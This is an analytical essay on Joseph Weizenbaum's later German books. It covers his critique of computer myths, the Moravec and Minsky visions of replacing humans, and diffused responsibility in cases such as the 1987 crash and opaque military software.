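# Joseph Weizenbaum's later German books: computer myths, responsibility and the internet

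## Weizenbaum's public role in Germany and the books that came from it

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a German-American computer scientist who became famous for ELIZA, a 1966 program that held typed conversations with people. He later became known for criticizing computers and what people expected from them. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote his main book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in English, but his most loyal audience was German. He moved back to Berlin in old age, and most of his later criticism appeared in short German books that grew out of debates, speeches and interviews.

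### From Berlin to ELIZA

Weizenbaum grew up in the centre of Berlin, the son of a Jewish furrier. Under the Nazis he had to leave his grammar school for a Jewish boys' school, where he met the children of poor families from eastern Europe. In *Joseph Weizenbaum 1923*, a thesis on his life and work, Matzat (2009) retells two of Weizenbaum's memories from those years. His father scolded him for bringing home a friend from one of these families. His father's German-Jewish acquaintances assured each other that the Nazis were only after the eastern Jews, and the boy sensed that this came close to agreeing with the Nazis. The family left for the United States in January 1936 and settled in Detroit. Weizenbaum studied mathematics there, helped build a computer at his university, and then worked at General Electric on the system that automated cheque processing for the Bank of America. MIT invited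 him in 1963.

ELIZA worked without any knowledge of what its users were writing about. Wilfried Brauer, the first professor of computer science in Hamburg, explained the method in a speech at a ceremony in Weizenbaum's honour, printed in *Ehrendoktor Joseph Weizenbaum* (Oberquelle, 2003). A script supplied keywords, each with rules for taking a sentence apart and building a reply. The program searched the typed sentence for keywords, picked the most important one and used its rules to turn pieces of the sentence into a reply. Someone who typed "I am unhappy at work" might read back "How long have you been unhappy at work?" The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by asking open questions. The choice was shrewd because such a therapist can keep a conversation going while knowing almost nothing about the world.

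Three reactions alarmed Weizenbaum. Some psychiatrists thought that DOCTOR could grow into an almost fully automatic psychotherapy. People who typed to the program, including his secretary, quickly formed an emotional bond with it. And many observers believed that ELIZA had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language, although he had warned against this conclusion in his first paper on it. Christian Strippel writes of the second reaction in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Myths and Criticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that probably nobody took ELIZA for an intelligent being, but many people apparently felt that it understood them.

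At first Weizenbaum answered the psychiatrists as an engineer, writing in a 1967 paper that the technical problems alone would delay automated therapy for a very long time. By 1976 his objection no longer depended on the state of the technology. In the preface to *Computer Power and Human Reason* he reduced his case to two claims: a human being is not a machine, and people should not give certain tasks to computers, whether or not computers can do them. The second claim, which is about what people ought to do, matters more for the German books.

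In the book's last chapter, Weizenbaum attacks what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason. Instrumental reason, an idea he took from the philosopher Max Horkheimer, is reasoning only about how to reach a goal and never about whether the goal is right. Applied to DOCTOR, it covers how well a program could conduct a session, at what cost, and how to improve it, but not whether someone in distress ought to have another person to talk to. Weizenbaum objected to the assumption that this one kind of reasoning is enough for everything. He wrote that he had nothing against reason as such, or against a rational use of science.

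The thesis is obviously vulnerable to an argument that Strippel reports from defenders of today's therapy apps. They point to the long waiting lists for human therapists and say that an app is better than no help. This is a strong argument for a patient on such a list, but the defenders take the shortage of therapists as given. Whether a society should put up with that shortage is the kind of question Weizenbaum wanted to keep open.

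### A German audience

Weizenbaum's public life in Germany began in November 1971, when he spoke at the opening of the University of Hamburg's institute for computer science. Klaus Brunnstein, one of the organisers, had invited him. Weizenbaum hesitated, understandably for a man whose family had fled the country, and Thomas von Randow, a science journalist at the weekly *Die Zeit* who knew him from MIT, helped to persuade him. *Die Zeit* printed the lecture on 21 January 1972 under the title "Alptraum Computer" (Computer Nightmare). The subtitle raised the question of whether the human brain was only a machine made of flesh. An English version followed in *Science* in May. Brauer found all the core ideas of the 1976 book already in the lecture, so German newspaper readers could read Weizenbaum's criticism four years before the book came out.

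Thomas Barthel, a programmer who heard Weizenbaum speak in Hamburg, remembered him saying that nobody can finish a complex program free of errors. Barthel had always blamed himself for the faults he failed to find, but Weizenbaum explained them as a property of large programs. In 1980, when Weizenbaum was a visiting professor in Hamburg, the two men helped found FORBIT, a small research and advice centre that took its questions from people affected by computers at work, such as typesetters who had lost their trade.

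Besides his post in Hamburg, Weizenbaum taught at the Technical University of Berlin in 1979/80 and later at Bremen and Freiburg. In 1984 he helped found FIfF, the German association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility, modelled on an American body he had also helped start. Barthel recalled Weizenbaum telling him by telephone that he simply had to come to Bonn for the founding meeting. By Barthel's account, Weizenbaum wanted no office in the association and only hoped to give critical computer scientists a voice.

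Christiane Floyd, a computer scientist and a friend of Weizenbaum's since 1972, gave the fullest account of what he meant to the German debate. In her speech at the Hamburg ceremony, which Oberquelle printed in full, she traced that debate to four worries in the 1970s: computers in working life, computers in weapons, data protection and privacy, and the habit of equating people with machines. Students, trade unionists and the peace movement shared these worries. Floyd said that many of them lacked clear ideas to express their concerns, and that they needed encouragement because nobody in authority welcomed such discussions. Weizenbaum's 1976 book supplied the ideas, and he provided the encouragement himself, above all between 1979 and 1981, when he worked in East and West Berlin, Hamburg and Sankt Augustin, appeared constantly in the media and gave his time to anyone looking for direction.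 Floyd said that his old colleagues had cast him out and that he became the prophet of another community, chiefly a German one.

Floyd connected the movement of the 1980s with some solid results: research on the effects of information technology, laws on the use of computers, agreements between firms and their staff, and methods of software design that start from the people who will use the software. It is hard to say how much of this Weizenbaum caused, since trade unions and the peace movement had their own reasons and Floyd was speaking as a friend on a festive day. Still, when she reread the book in 2003, she found its old arguments technically obsolete, though its basic ideas were intact. She also pointed out that the German title, *Die Macht der Computer und die Ohnmacht der Vernunft*, means "the power of computers and the powerlessness of reason". There is no mention of powerlessness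 in the English title. Floyd thought the change was deliberate, perhaps to suit German philosophical debate. If so, German readers met a gloomier Weizenbaum than American readers did. Brauer ended his own speech by saying that reason is not powerless against computers, which contradicts the German title.

Bernd Neumann, who spoke at the same ceremony for the field that Weizenbaum had attacked, gives better evidence of the limits of Weizenbaum's influence. Neumann had come from MIT to Hamburg in 1971, enthusiastic about artificial intelligence, and found the criticism hard to come to terms with. It raised the question of whether the work to which he and his colleagues meant to give their lives was ethically defensible. Students asked whether research on pattern recognition should continue when cruise missiles used it to navigate. The research continued because the methods also had peaceful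 uses. Neumann could not remember anyone changing fields immediately, but for years practically every larger meeting on artificial intelligence in Germany included a discussion of its consequences. Hamburg also included the social effects of computing in its degree course from the start and expanded that part of the course in the late 1990s.

Weizenbaum received several German honours after he retired from MIT in 1988 and moved to Berlin in 1996. Bremen gave him an honorary doctorate in 1998 and Hamburg another in 2003, after two from American colleges. The Federal Republic awarded him the Grand Cross of the Order of Merit in 2001. In 2007 Silvia Holzinger and Peter Haas released a documentary about him, *Weizenbaum. Rebel at Work*. After his death, FIfF reprinted in *Ein Kaleidoskop von Erinnerungen* (2008) an official citation thanking him for building a bridge across the Atlantic and for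 social criticism that was unorthodox "but constructive".

An institution can look open-minded by honouring a critic and still carry on as before. The German Informatics Society, the field's professional body, did at least change its tone. Around 1979 its president told Barthel and his colleagues at the end of a conference that computer science should not concern itself further with people whom computers had put out of work. In 1992 the society's section on computing and society gave Weizenbaum a prize, and in 2003 the society made him an honorary member. But a plan for an honorary doctorate at the Technical University of Berlin failed, and the Humboldt University turned down another proposal. At least one member of the Humboldt committee took his criticism of artificial intelligence for hostility to technology in general. Matzat lists the Humboldt University among those that honoured him,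 apparently by mistake.

### The books and their form

A man in such demand as a speaker leaves a great many transcripts. *Kurs auf den Eisberg* (Course for the Iceberg, 1984) was the first of his books to appear only in German. The main volumes after it were these:

- *Sind Computer die besseren Menschen?* (Are Computers the Better Humans?), Pendo, Zurich, 1990, with a Piper edition in 1992: a debate with the Bremen computer scientist Klaus Haefner, under the editorship of Michael Haller.
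- *Wer erfindet die Computermythen? Der Fortschritt in den großen Irrtum* (Who Invents the Computer Myths? Progress into the Great Error), Herder, Freiburg, 1993: on false beliefs about computers, and on a faith in science that Weizenbaum compared to religion.
- *Computermacht und Gesellschaft. Freie Reden* (Computer Power and Society: Free Speeches), Suhrkamp, Frankfurt, 2001: a collection of talks, with Gunna Wendt and Franz Klug as editors, on subjects that include military research and the scientist's duty to refuse some kinds of work.
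- *Wo sind sie, die Inseln der Vernunft im Cyberstrom?* (Where Are They, the Islands of Reason in the Cyberstream?), Herder, Freiburg, 2006: interviews with Gunna Wendt, available in English since 2015 as *Islands in the Cyberstream*.

Oberquelle's bibliography also lists a smaller Herder title from 1996, *Was bringt uns die Computerwelt?* (What Does the Computer World Bring Us?). The dates given for Weizenbaum's books are not always reliable. *Computer Power and Human Reason* was published in 1976, but Matzat dates it to 1987 and the Weizenbaum Institute's own reading list to 1977.

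Wendt worked on at least two of the volumes. She studied sociology and psychology and was a freelance author in Munich, partly for radio, and the books suit listeners as much as readers. They are also small. The bookseller's record lists *Computermacht und Gesellschaft* (Weizenbaum, 2001) at 139 pages in pocket format. Its texts are something between the essays described in the blurb and the speeches promised in the subtitle.

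The spoken form suited Weizenbaum's convictions. Barthel said that Weizenbaum, citing George Orwell, thought it a duty to put the simplest truths in the simplest words, and that people from factories and offices therefore understood him. He preferred stories to definitions. A memorial speech on the Universität Hamburg website describes a panel in Munich in the late 1980s at which Marvin Minsky, a leading figure in artificial intelligence at MIT, dreamed aloud of wiring his brain to large databases. The audience sat in embarrassed silence. Weizenbaum wished Minsky a long life, then said he dreamed that on the day after Minsky's death, friends would find a letter in Minsky's desk saying he had not meant it. The reply was funny and memorable, but it gave no reason why linking a brain to a database would be bad.

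Much the same is true of his more serious examples. In a 1985 interview quoted by Strippel, Weizenbaum called the computer "a fundamentally conservative force". He argued that a growing population would have forced banks to decentralise if computers had not let them go on as they were. He had worked on the banks' computer system, so the example carries some authority, but the argument is thin. Nobody knows what the banks would have done without computers, and one industry is not enough to support a claim about society as a whole. He would have had to address these objections in a treatise, but an interview can simply move on to the next question.

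The form also encourages Weizenbaum to repeat himself and to give few references. A speaker can reuse an old story with a new audience, and a collection then prints it more than once. Without references, readers often have to trust his memory for a figure or an anecdote. The debate with Haefner is better in this respect because an opponent is present to object. Brunnstein and Oberquelle enjoyed how elegantly Weizenbaum countered what they called Haefner's absurd theses, but they were writing to celebrate Weizenbaum, and Haefner's side deserves a reader without that motive. The 1976 book remains the best source for definitions and connected reasoning. The later volumes apply its ideas to schools, the internet and war, in language that readers can follow without training.

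### After his death

Weizenbaum died near Berlin in March 2008. In 2014 the German government decided to set up a national institute for internet research, which opened in Berlin in 2017 under his name. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *About Joseph Weizenbaum*, it bears his name because his informed criticism of blind faith in technology and his call for responsibility serve as a model for its work. The institute is publicly funded, and its task includes helping to shape digital technology. Brauer, who insisted that Weizenbaum was no enemy of computer science, would have seen no contradiction in naming such an institute after a critic who had told scientists to say no.

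In 2026 the institute marked two anniversaries: sixty years of ELIZA and fifty years of computer criticism, which it counts from *Computer Power and Human Reason*. The Weizenbaum Institute's *New Publication* (2026) announced that Strippel's booklet had come out in English in May, in a series shared with Berlin's state centre for political education. The programme for September included a talk on a new book by eight researchers about ELIZA's code and history, which the Weizenbaum Institute's *Inventing ELIZA* (2026) describes as the first comprehensive critical analysis of the chatbot. The November event, the Weizenbaum Institute's *Insufferable Tools* (2026), was an evening with the media theorist Sarah Sharma on how technology companies turn their users into tools.

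Scholars disagree about how well the criticism has aged. The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022) reread the 1976 book, by then in its fifteenth German printing, and gave his response the title *Schlecht gealtert* ("aged badly"). Lucy Suchman (2026), who has studied communication between people and machines since the 1980s, takes the other side in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, published in the institute's journal. She argues that people make sense of each other by working it out together in an open world, and that no translation into digital input captures this ability, however much the technology changes. Her claim is about what computers cannot do, so technical progress could more easily undermine it than Weizenbaum's claim about what people should not ask of computers.

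The German books have only a small place in these commemorations. Both anniversaries mark work that Weizenbaum published in English, and the reading list in Strippel's booklet includes the English translation of the 2006 interviews but not the 1993 or 2001 volumes.

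## The myths about computers in Wer erfindet die Computermythen? (1993)

In his 1993 book, Weizenbaum answered the question in the title bluntly, saying that computer scientists invent the myths and a public that trusts science too readily keeps them alive. By computer myths he meant common false ideas about computers, for instance that a computer can solve any problem or that a human being is a kind of machine. Matzat's thesis, which cites the book by page, also quotes the 2001 volume, where Weizenbaum called the early computer specialists wildly irresponsible in their reports to the public, which had presented the machine as a giant brain from the start.

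### Science as a religion

Weizenbaum begins with science in general (pp. 17–19). He thought that natural science had taken on all the features of an organised religion, with students as novices, young professors as priests and older professors as monsignors. Scientists who stray are treated as heretics by their colleagues, who cast them out and then say that they were never real scientists. In 2001 he added cathedrals to the comparison, and Nobel laureates as cardinals (p. 36). Everyone else belongs to the mass of believers, who accept what they cannot check. Nearly all of them are sure that the earth goes round the sun, but hardly any could give a reason. He used the example again in an interview with the media scholar Pörksen (2000), *Das Menschenbild der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, and added that this belief even contradicts what people see every day.

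In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, the English edition of the interview, Pörksen recalls a parable that Weizenbaum made up over dinner and called the curriculum vitae of a counterexample. Someone finds a fact that contradicts the accepted theory. Before looking at the fact, the experts want to know who this person is, which school he comes from and where he has published. One poor answer can be enough for them to reject the counterexample.

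In *"Künstliche Intelligenz" als Endlösung der Menschenfrage* ("Artificial Intelligence" as the Final Solution of the Human Question), a lecture he gave at Klagenfurt in Austria in February 1990, Weizenbaum compared scientists to a compulsive gambler. The gambler believes that he wins when he carries an apple in his left pocket. When he loses, he keeps the theory and decides that he should have taken off a shoe as well. Weizenbaum said that scientists patch their theories in the same way, so no counterexample can refute them. The parable describes something real, but he pushed the comparison too far. He then mentioned relativity and quantum mechanics, which replaced theories that had grown too complicated, and gamblers have no equivalent of that. It is also not blind faith to believe astronomers about the earth, since anyone who doubts them can learn the subject and check.

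Weizenbaum's argument about computers depends only on a weaker and more convincing claim, that people see technology work every day and give scientists the credit, while the theories behind it become harder to follow. In 2001 he called it a paradox that the believers grow more fervent as they understand less. When the same scientists announce that they will soon capture a whole person in a computer, listeners cannot judge the claim. He compared them to medieval believers asked to assess their theologians (2001, pp. 38–39). The prestige scientists gain from technology such as television carries over to their claims about the mind, although a working television is no evidence that a machine can hold a human mind.

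### The computer as a problem solver

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program for logic puzzles and similar formal tasks and called it the General Problem Solver. Weizenbaum objected to the name (p. 23) because it had helped to introduce the computer to the public as a machine that could solve any problem. In a lecture at Mainz in 2000, which Matzat quotes at length, he traced the same myth to a misreading of Alan Turing. Turing had shown that a single machine can carry out any computation that another computer can. Popular retellings turned this into the idea that computers can solve every problem, although Turing had also proved that no such machine can solve certain mathematical problems.

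The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint about the field's name. She calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term that John McCarthy coined for a grant proposal, to attract funders and distance himself from a rival school. McCarthy and his co-authors, including Minsky, conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence and then, by Bender's account, argued as if this were true. Her criticism is a little harsh, because researchers need working assumptions, and a conjecture becomes a myth only when somebody reports it as a finding.

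Weizenbaum distrusted the word "problem" because it suggests a task that only needs the right method. In his example at Mainz, the present situation is a car parked where it cannot stay overnight, and the goal is to have it in a legal space. The driver has to move the car, so he needs an empty space, and to find one he needs a way of searching. Each step produces smaller problems, and for each the driver looks at which tools he has, until nothing is left to solve. The General Problem Solver worked in much the same way. It compared the present state with the goal, looked for a step that would reduce the difference, and set a subgoal when it could not take that step directly.

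He then explained the Vietnam War by the same procedure. The present situation is that South Vietnam may turn communist, and the goal is to keep the North Vietnamese where they are. The available tool is the military, which is not strong enough. Advisers could improve it, but the North Vietnamese might shoot them. Troops could protect the advisers, and so the United States is at war. In this example of instrumental reason, every step makes sense given the one before, and nobody has a reason at any step to ask whether the goal was right.

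The example is weak as history, because it involves no computers and governments slid into wars by small steps long before anyone wrote programs. Weizenbaum said that this habit of thought had sunk into people's unconscious, including politicians', but he offered no evidence that computers had put it there. The example works much better as a warning to planners, who can easily treat a goal as settled because they have found good answers to everything that follows from it.

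Weizenbaum went further and said that computers cannot solve social and political problems. In his view, people only turn the problem into a different one, and after a while they believe they have solved the first. At Klagenfurt he gave the example of American schools that bought computers to teach children who could not read. He wanted to know first why they could not, and suggested that some were too frightened at school to learn. When Pörksen brought up the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, who hoped that merging people and machines would undermine the division between men and women, Weizenbaum replied that she had moved a social conflict into technology and then claimed a technical solution for it.

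Both replies are reasonable, but the general rule is too strong. Sewers and clean water ended cholera in European cities without anyone first making those cities just. Weizenbaum guarded against such objections by telling Pörksen that human problems are never solved in this way "once and for all", but almost no solution of any kind is permanent.

### Moravec, Minsky and the copied person

Weizenbaum thought the most dangerous myth was that human beings are machines, and rather poor ones. He believed that the prestige of science had persuaded people that artificial intelligence and genetics could produce artificial beings closer to perfection than natural humans (p. 40). His main example was Hans Moravec, who ran a robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University and wrote *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, 1988). At Klagenfurt, Weizenbaum read long passages from the book aloud in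 his own German translation.

Moravec's position rests on his view that the essence of a person is the pattern and process that go on in the head and body, not the machinery that supports them. If the process continues in a computer, he wrote, the person continues, and "the rest is mere jelly". He predicted that human beings will build robots that think and act as people do, though they differ in every physical detail. These children of our minds will at first work for us, then seek their own fortune while we fade away like aged parents. He expected very little to be lost, because the robots can carry on human culture and even the minds of individuals. In a 1998 interview that Matzat quotes, Moravec said he knew of "no credible hint" that a sufficiently powerful computer could not emulate the essential behaviour of any arrangement of nerve cells.

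Moravec saw this as a hopeful story about children who outgrow their parents. Weizenbaum was fair to him and told his audience that "little will be lost" meant that everything valuable about people would be passed on, not that people are worth little.

Weizenbaum's MIT colleague Marvin Minsky appears in these texts mainly through remarks that Weizenbaum reported. Minsky called the brain "merely a meat machine". He said that God had been a mediocre engineer and that people would be lucky if the robots kept them as pets. Weizenbaum pointed out to Pörksen that English distinguishes living flesh from meat, which is dead and which anyone may fry, while German has one word for both. He also recalled a seminar with Minsky around 1970 where the participants discussed where people's loyalty should lie if humanity came into conflict with the intelligence in the universe, and where he was the only one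 who voted for humanity.

Weizenbaum used a compact disc to explain how such people imagined immortality. A Beethoven quartet on a disc is a single enormous number, written in zeros and ones. A machine can copy this number without error, so after a thousand generations of copying the music is as good as at the start, while a tape recording would have decayed into noise. If a person were also such a number, a robot with a rusty part could have itself copied and live for ever.

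Perfect copying preserves whatever the first recording captured, but that recording may be incomplete. A compact disc, for example, leaves out all frequencies above the range of human hearing. Moravec therefore had to show that a record of the pattern would contain everything that matters about a person, and Weizenbaum denied that it would.

### Weizenbaum's replies

Weizenbaum said he had read some 25 reviews of *Mind Children*, and they dwelt on whether anyone could build such robots. He believed that nobody could, but he thought it more important to ask why intelligent and likeable people worked on the plan with such enthusiasm, why society paid for it and why almost no one protested. He feared the idea more than the robots because, he said, people who expect humanity to disappear anyway may come to find a nuclear war less terrible.

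In the lecture, Weizenbaum told the audience that he knew he was speaking in a country that had taken part in the "final solution", and that his colleagues were now calling for humanity to disappear in order to make a better world. He made the same accusation in the lecture's title. In the 2006 book he linked this to eugenics, the attempt to breed better people (p. 87). He wrote that the "architects of humanity" had set out to exterminate a certain class of people because they did not suit them, and he was not sure that this history would stay in the past.

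Pörksen told Weizenbaum that he did not see the point of the analogy. Weizenbaum answered that it was bound to occur to a German Jew and that someone else would probably notice something different. He said the Nazis and Moravec shared a contempt for actual human beings and a fantasy of a perfect new one. Calling Jews vermin had made it easier for the Nazis to murder them, he argued, and seeing people as meat machines likewise removes any need to respect them.

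The analogy explains Weizenbaum's horror better than it describes Moravec. Nazi propagandists used "vermin" to mark out one group for killing, whereas Minsky's phrase applies to everyone. Moravec expected people to fade away but did not propose killing anyone. As Pörksen objected, people have also long talked about the heart as a pump without becoming crueller. Weizenbaum granted that such comparisons are useful and even necessary in science. He objected to the claim that the brain is *nothing more than* a machine, and said he would like to strike such phrases from every scientific text. This is his best reply, since a surgeon can treat the heart as a pump and still think the patient is more than a machine. When Pörksen said that the dream of an artificial human was as old as the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, Weizenbaum answered that its age only proved its power. The difference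 now was that people expected science to make it come true.

His explanation of the researchers' motives is much weaker. He wrote that Moravec and Minsky were driven "quite simply" by womb envy (p. 44). Men cannot bear children, he argued, so they make artificial ones that are immortal and intelligent from the start. As evidence, he noted that nearly all the researchers were men, that the women in the field worked on other things, and that Moravec himself spoke of children. The printed Klagenfurt lecture gives both Moravec and Robert Jastrow, another author with similar hopes, the first name Heinz. In it, Weizenbaum asks why they are all called Heinz, then says only that they are nearly all men.

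This argument is weak. Men also dominated bridge building and the oil industry, and writers of both sexes call their books their children. Nothing Moravec did could have counted against the diagnosis, and even a correct diagnosis would have no bearing on whether his theory of the person was true. Weizenbaum also broke his own rule against "nothing more than" claims with the phrase "quite simply womb envy". He was more careful with Pörksen, treating envy as one motive alongside the wish to play God. It was fair to ask why a small and very uniform group of men should decide what would count as an improvement on humanity, but he could have asked this without Freud.

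Weizenbaum concluded that scientists should not do such research. When asked at Klagenfurt how anyone could know where to stop, he said that nobody can fix the moment when day turns into night, but everyone knows that midnight is night. His example of a clear case was an atomic bomb the size of a fountain pen. The test works for the bomb because hardly anyone would disagree, but it does not work for *Mind Children*, since by his own report his colleagues found everything in the book self-evident and could not understand why it appalled him. He also declined to say that Harvard should not have printed the book, and admitted that this conflicted with his dismay that it had.

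### Two claims about people and machines

Weizenbaum held that a string of bits cannot represent a human being without leaving out something essential, a claim Matzat cites to the 2006 book (pp. 106–107). He also held that it degrades people to measure them against machines, whatever the result. He rarely kept the two claims separate.

Weizenbaum supported the claim about bits mostly with stories. In one, a man feels a hand on his shoulder. It means one thing if the police are looking for him and another if he is sitting in a library after a quarrel with his girlfriend. Weizenbaum said at Klagenfurt that one must have a shoulder to understand this, and that an artificial one would not be the same. He had understood *King Lear* at 23, differently at 40, and differently again at 67, when he had four daughters. He also said that people know a great deal they cannot say, which is why poets write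 poems.

These stories make a good case that a robot from a laboratory would not understand life as a human being does. They are less effective against Moravec, because his copied person would start out with the original's memories, including those of the shoulder and the daughters. The argument from what people cannot say fails because a recording of a quartet holds much that no listener could put into words, and current AI systems learn from examples without anyone having to state the rules. Weizenbaum also conceded that his understanding of *Lear* at 23 had been different but not false. If there are several kinds of understanding, a machine might have another.

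In the 1992 debate volume with Klaus Haefner, Weizenbaum refused to discuss whether humans and machines differ in principle. He said this was no question at all and found it deeply frightening that people even had to talk about it (p. 114). He also said that humans are not a subset of machines (p. 101) and that nobody can measure what is essential in them (p. 134). He had shared a pillow with his wife for 33 years, he said, and still could not read her thoughts (p. 117). Haefner could have used the same story against him. Weizenbaum never doubted that his wife had a mind, although he could not look into it, so he must have relied on something else, such as how she talked and behaved.

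By that standard, machines now confuse even careful people. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick describes how the biologist Richard Dawkins gave the chatbot Claude the text of his novel in 2026, admired its subtle understanding and told it that it was conscious. Gleick thinks Dawkins was taken in. The chatbot can talk about *Lear* at length, but its fluency does not settle their disagreement.

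Weizenbaum saw early that it was unwise to defend human beings by listing what machines cannot do. He wrote on page 27 that people say "but a machine can't do that", and a few years later it can. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within about ten years, through speed and memory rather than important new ideas. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. When Pörksen suggested that people might take heart from the failures of artificial intelligence, Weizenbaum called this nonsense, because nobody should measure human dignity by how well a computer plays chess.

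By late 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Anyone who had based human dignity on mathematical genius would now need another basis for it. Weizenbaum's claim about comparison is unaffected, because it never depended on what machines could do. His claim about bits also stands, since a proof is not a copy of a person, and no one has yet made such a copy, so nobody knows what it would lack. But this claim has less support than before, because the clumsiness of machines no longer makes it more plausible. His confidence about the future looks less justified. He told Pörksen that machines of the kind Moravec imagined would come only in the distant future, if at all, and that it made little sense to debate whether they were feasible. Moravec's forty years, counted from the Klagenfurt lecture, run until 2030. Robots have not replaced anyone's body,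 but the part of the forecast about intelligence no longer looks absurd, and people have practical reasons to discuss it.

Sarasin makes a similar division in his attack on the 1976 book. He finds its argument contradictory because Weizenbaum insists that computers understand nothing and do only what programmers tell them, but then credits them with power over human reason. Sarasin considers this power imaginary, since it comes from people's picture of the computer. He also criticises Weizenbaum for overlooking the personal computer. Alan Kay of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto had already described a flat, portable machine for children in 1972, while Weizenbaum kept writing about "the computer" as if there were only one kind. Yet Sarasin grants that the warning against an artificial intelligence that might overtake us is still timely in principle, unlike the analysis around it.

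Sarasin does not discuss the 1993 book. The charge of contradiction only partly applies to it, because its subject is how a false picture can have real effects if enough people act on it. The complaint about personal computers still applies, because Weizenbaum kept taking his examples from professors at MIT and Carnegie Mellon long after ordinary people had computers at home. Other readers have found the 1976 book more useful than Sarasin did. *The Limits of Computation*, for example, returns to it and to ELIZA to understand ChatGPT.

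Suchman, writing in October 2026, defends something close to the claim about bits. She locates the difference between people and machines in how people make sense of each other together, which is a better place to look than where Weizenbaum put it, deep inside each person where nobody can examine it. Machines' success in mathematics is not a counterexample, because a proof follows fixed rules and a program can check every step. Long conversations and shared work with machines would be a harder test, and Suchman's case would be stronger if she said what result would change her mind. She adds that she does not want to belittle what the systems can do, but to draw attention back to the people and economic interests responsible for their effects, which is also the most useful response to a computer myth.

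Weizenbaum turned to an unorthodox form of religion to explain what gives human beings their worth, if not their abilities. He told Pörksen that God is love, and that God had therefore been present even in Auschwitz, where some prisoners had nothing left to give but a hand on another's shoulder. Readers who do not share this belief can still conclude that human worth does not depend on abilities. Most people already think that a newborn child or a man with severe dementia has full human dignity, although many machines can do more than either.

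## Responsibility and war in Computermacht und Gesellschaft (2001)

In *Computermacht und Gesellschaft*, Weizenbaum asked who is responsible for what computers do and found that often nobody is. He said society has developed the technique of spreading responsibility so that no one has it (p. 33, as cited by Matzat). He called responsibility a social question, not a technical one. A better program will not restore it, because people have to decide who is responsible.

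Busse (1999), writing at Tübingen, shared Weizenbaum's worry and called the diffusion of responsibility the core problem of computer ethics. The phrase covers two situations. Sometimes many people each do something small and sensible, and together they produce a result that none of them chose. At other times someone chooses the result and then blames a machine or an employer. Weizenbaum rarely separated the two, although they call for different remedies.

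### The crash of October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares lost 22.6 per cent, its largest fall in a single day. In Weizenbaum's explanation of the crash (pp. 67–68), investors had bought personal computers that received share prices from Wall Street almost instantly. Their programs analysed the prices and sent orders back to the exchange. The method seemed to guarantee a profit to anyone who was fast enough, so more and more people joined in.

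The market connected the investors' computers, even though no cable ran between them. If one program ordered 100,000 General Motors shares, the price moved. The other programs registered the change and placed their own orders, which moved the price again. The investors had unintentionally built a single system. Weizenbaum said that systems theory, which studies how connected parts act on each other, would have shown that this system could become unstable. By his account every computer did its job that day, but nobody had designed the whole system, had authority over it or could switch it off.

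If a 1 per cent fall in share prices leads programs to sell enough shares to push prices down by another half per cent, and each further fall is half the one before, the slide stops at about 2 per cent in all. If each fall instead sets off another at least as large, the slide does not stop by itself. The outcome depends on how many programs follow the same rule, which no single owner can see.

President Reagan appointed a task force under the banker Nicholas Brady to investigate the 1987 crash, and its findings of January 1988 support Weizenbaum on the main point. It found that shares, futures and options had behaved as one market, although separate exchanges and agencies supervised them. The task force traced much of the selling to portfolio insurance, a method that large funds used to limit their losses. Whenever share prices fell, the funds sold futures, which are contracts on the later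 price of a basket of shares. These sales pushed prices down further, which led the funds to sell more.

Weizenbaum's story differs in its details from the task force's account, which pointed to a fairly small number of big institutions rather than a crowd of people with personal computers. Portfolio insurance was supposed to provide protection, not a sure profit. His sure profit fits another technique, index arbitrage, in which traders buy in the cheaper of two markets and sell in the more expensive one. Index arbitrage spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to shares in New York. The slide had begun with ordinary bad news about the trade deficit, interest rates and a tax bill, and human traders made it worse by selling because they expected the funds to sell more. The machines did not all work either, since the New York exchange's order system could not keep up.

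Some people and institutions also bore responsibility. Two finance professors at Berkeley, Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, had invented portfolio insurance and sold it to clients, and the fund managers who bought it could have asked what would happen if everyone sold at once. The exchanges could stop trading but had no agreed rule for when to do so. The task force proposed automatic halts, which the exchanges introduced in 1988. When automated selling drove American prices down sharply again on 6 May 2010, a five-second pause in the Chicago futures market helped to end the slide. The halts are good evidence for Weizenbaum's remark on page 33, because nobody had to understand every trading program before giving someone the job of stopping them.

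Weizenbaum also worried about international speculators who control more money than the governments and banks of the large nations combined (p. 24). He argued that anyone who can move the value of the dollar has a share in governing, though nobody elected them. This is a serious complaint about democracy but a poor example of dispersed responsibility, because a fund manager who bets against a currency knows what he is doing and collects the profit.

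### Programs that nobody understands

Weizenbaum had reached the same conclusion by a different argument in his 1972 article for *Die Zeit*. Teams of programmers had built the Pentagon's huge systems, including those that selected targets in Vietnam, over many years. By the time such a system went into use, most of its programmers had left. It then made decisions by rules that nobody knew. No one could change it much, because a change made without detailed knowledge might cripple it, and too many people depended on it for anyone to scrap it. In the 2006 book he said this was true of most large computer systems in use worldwide, because the history of their development had been lost (pp. 116–117).

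Weizenbaum contrasted these military systems with Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. Users who think Mathlab has got an integral wrong can compare its answer with the theory of integration. Unless the program contains a mistake, their dispute is then with the theory. The military systems rested on no such theory. Programmers had patched them until they worked, so a general who disliked the output had no theory to dispute. Weizenbaum's father used to settle questions by saying "It is written", but a reader can at least imagine the author of a scripture, work out his values and disagree with him. Weizenbaum wrote that responsibility had evaporated because the Pentagon's programs had no author in this sense.

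Weizenbaum was right that old software was a patchwork, but he exaggerated how hard it was to change. Before the year 2000, programmers worldwide repaired old software that stored years as two digits, much of it written by people long gone. The work was slow and very expensive, but it succeeded. People are also still responsible for using a program when they don't understand how it works. If a ministry uses software it cannot explain to make decisions, the minister has chosen to do so, and a court or a parliament can ask him why.

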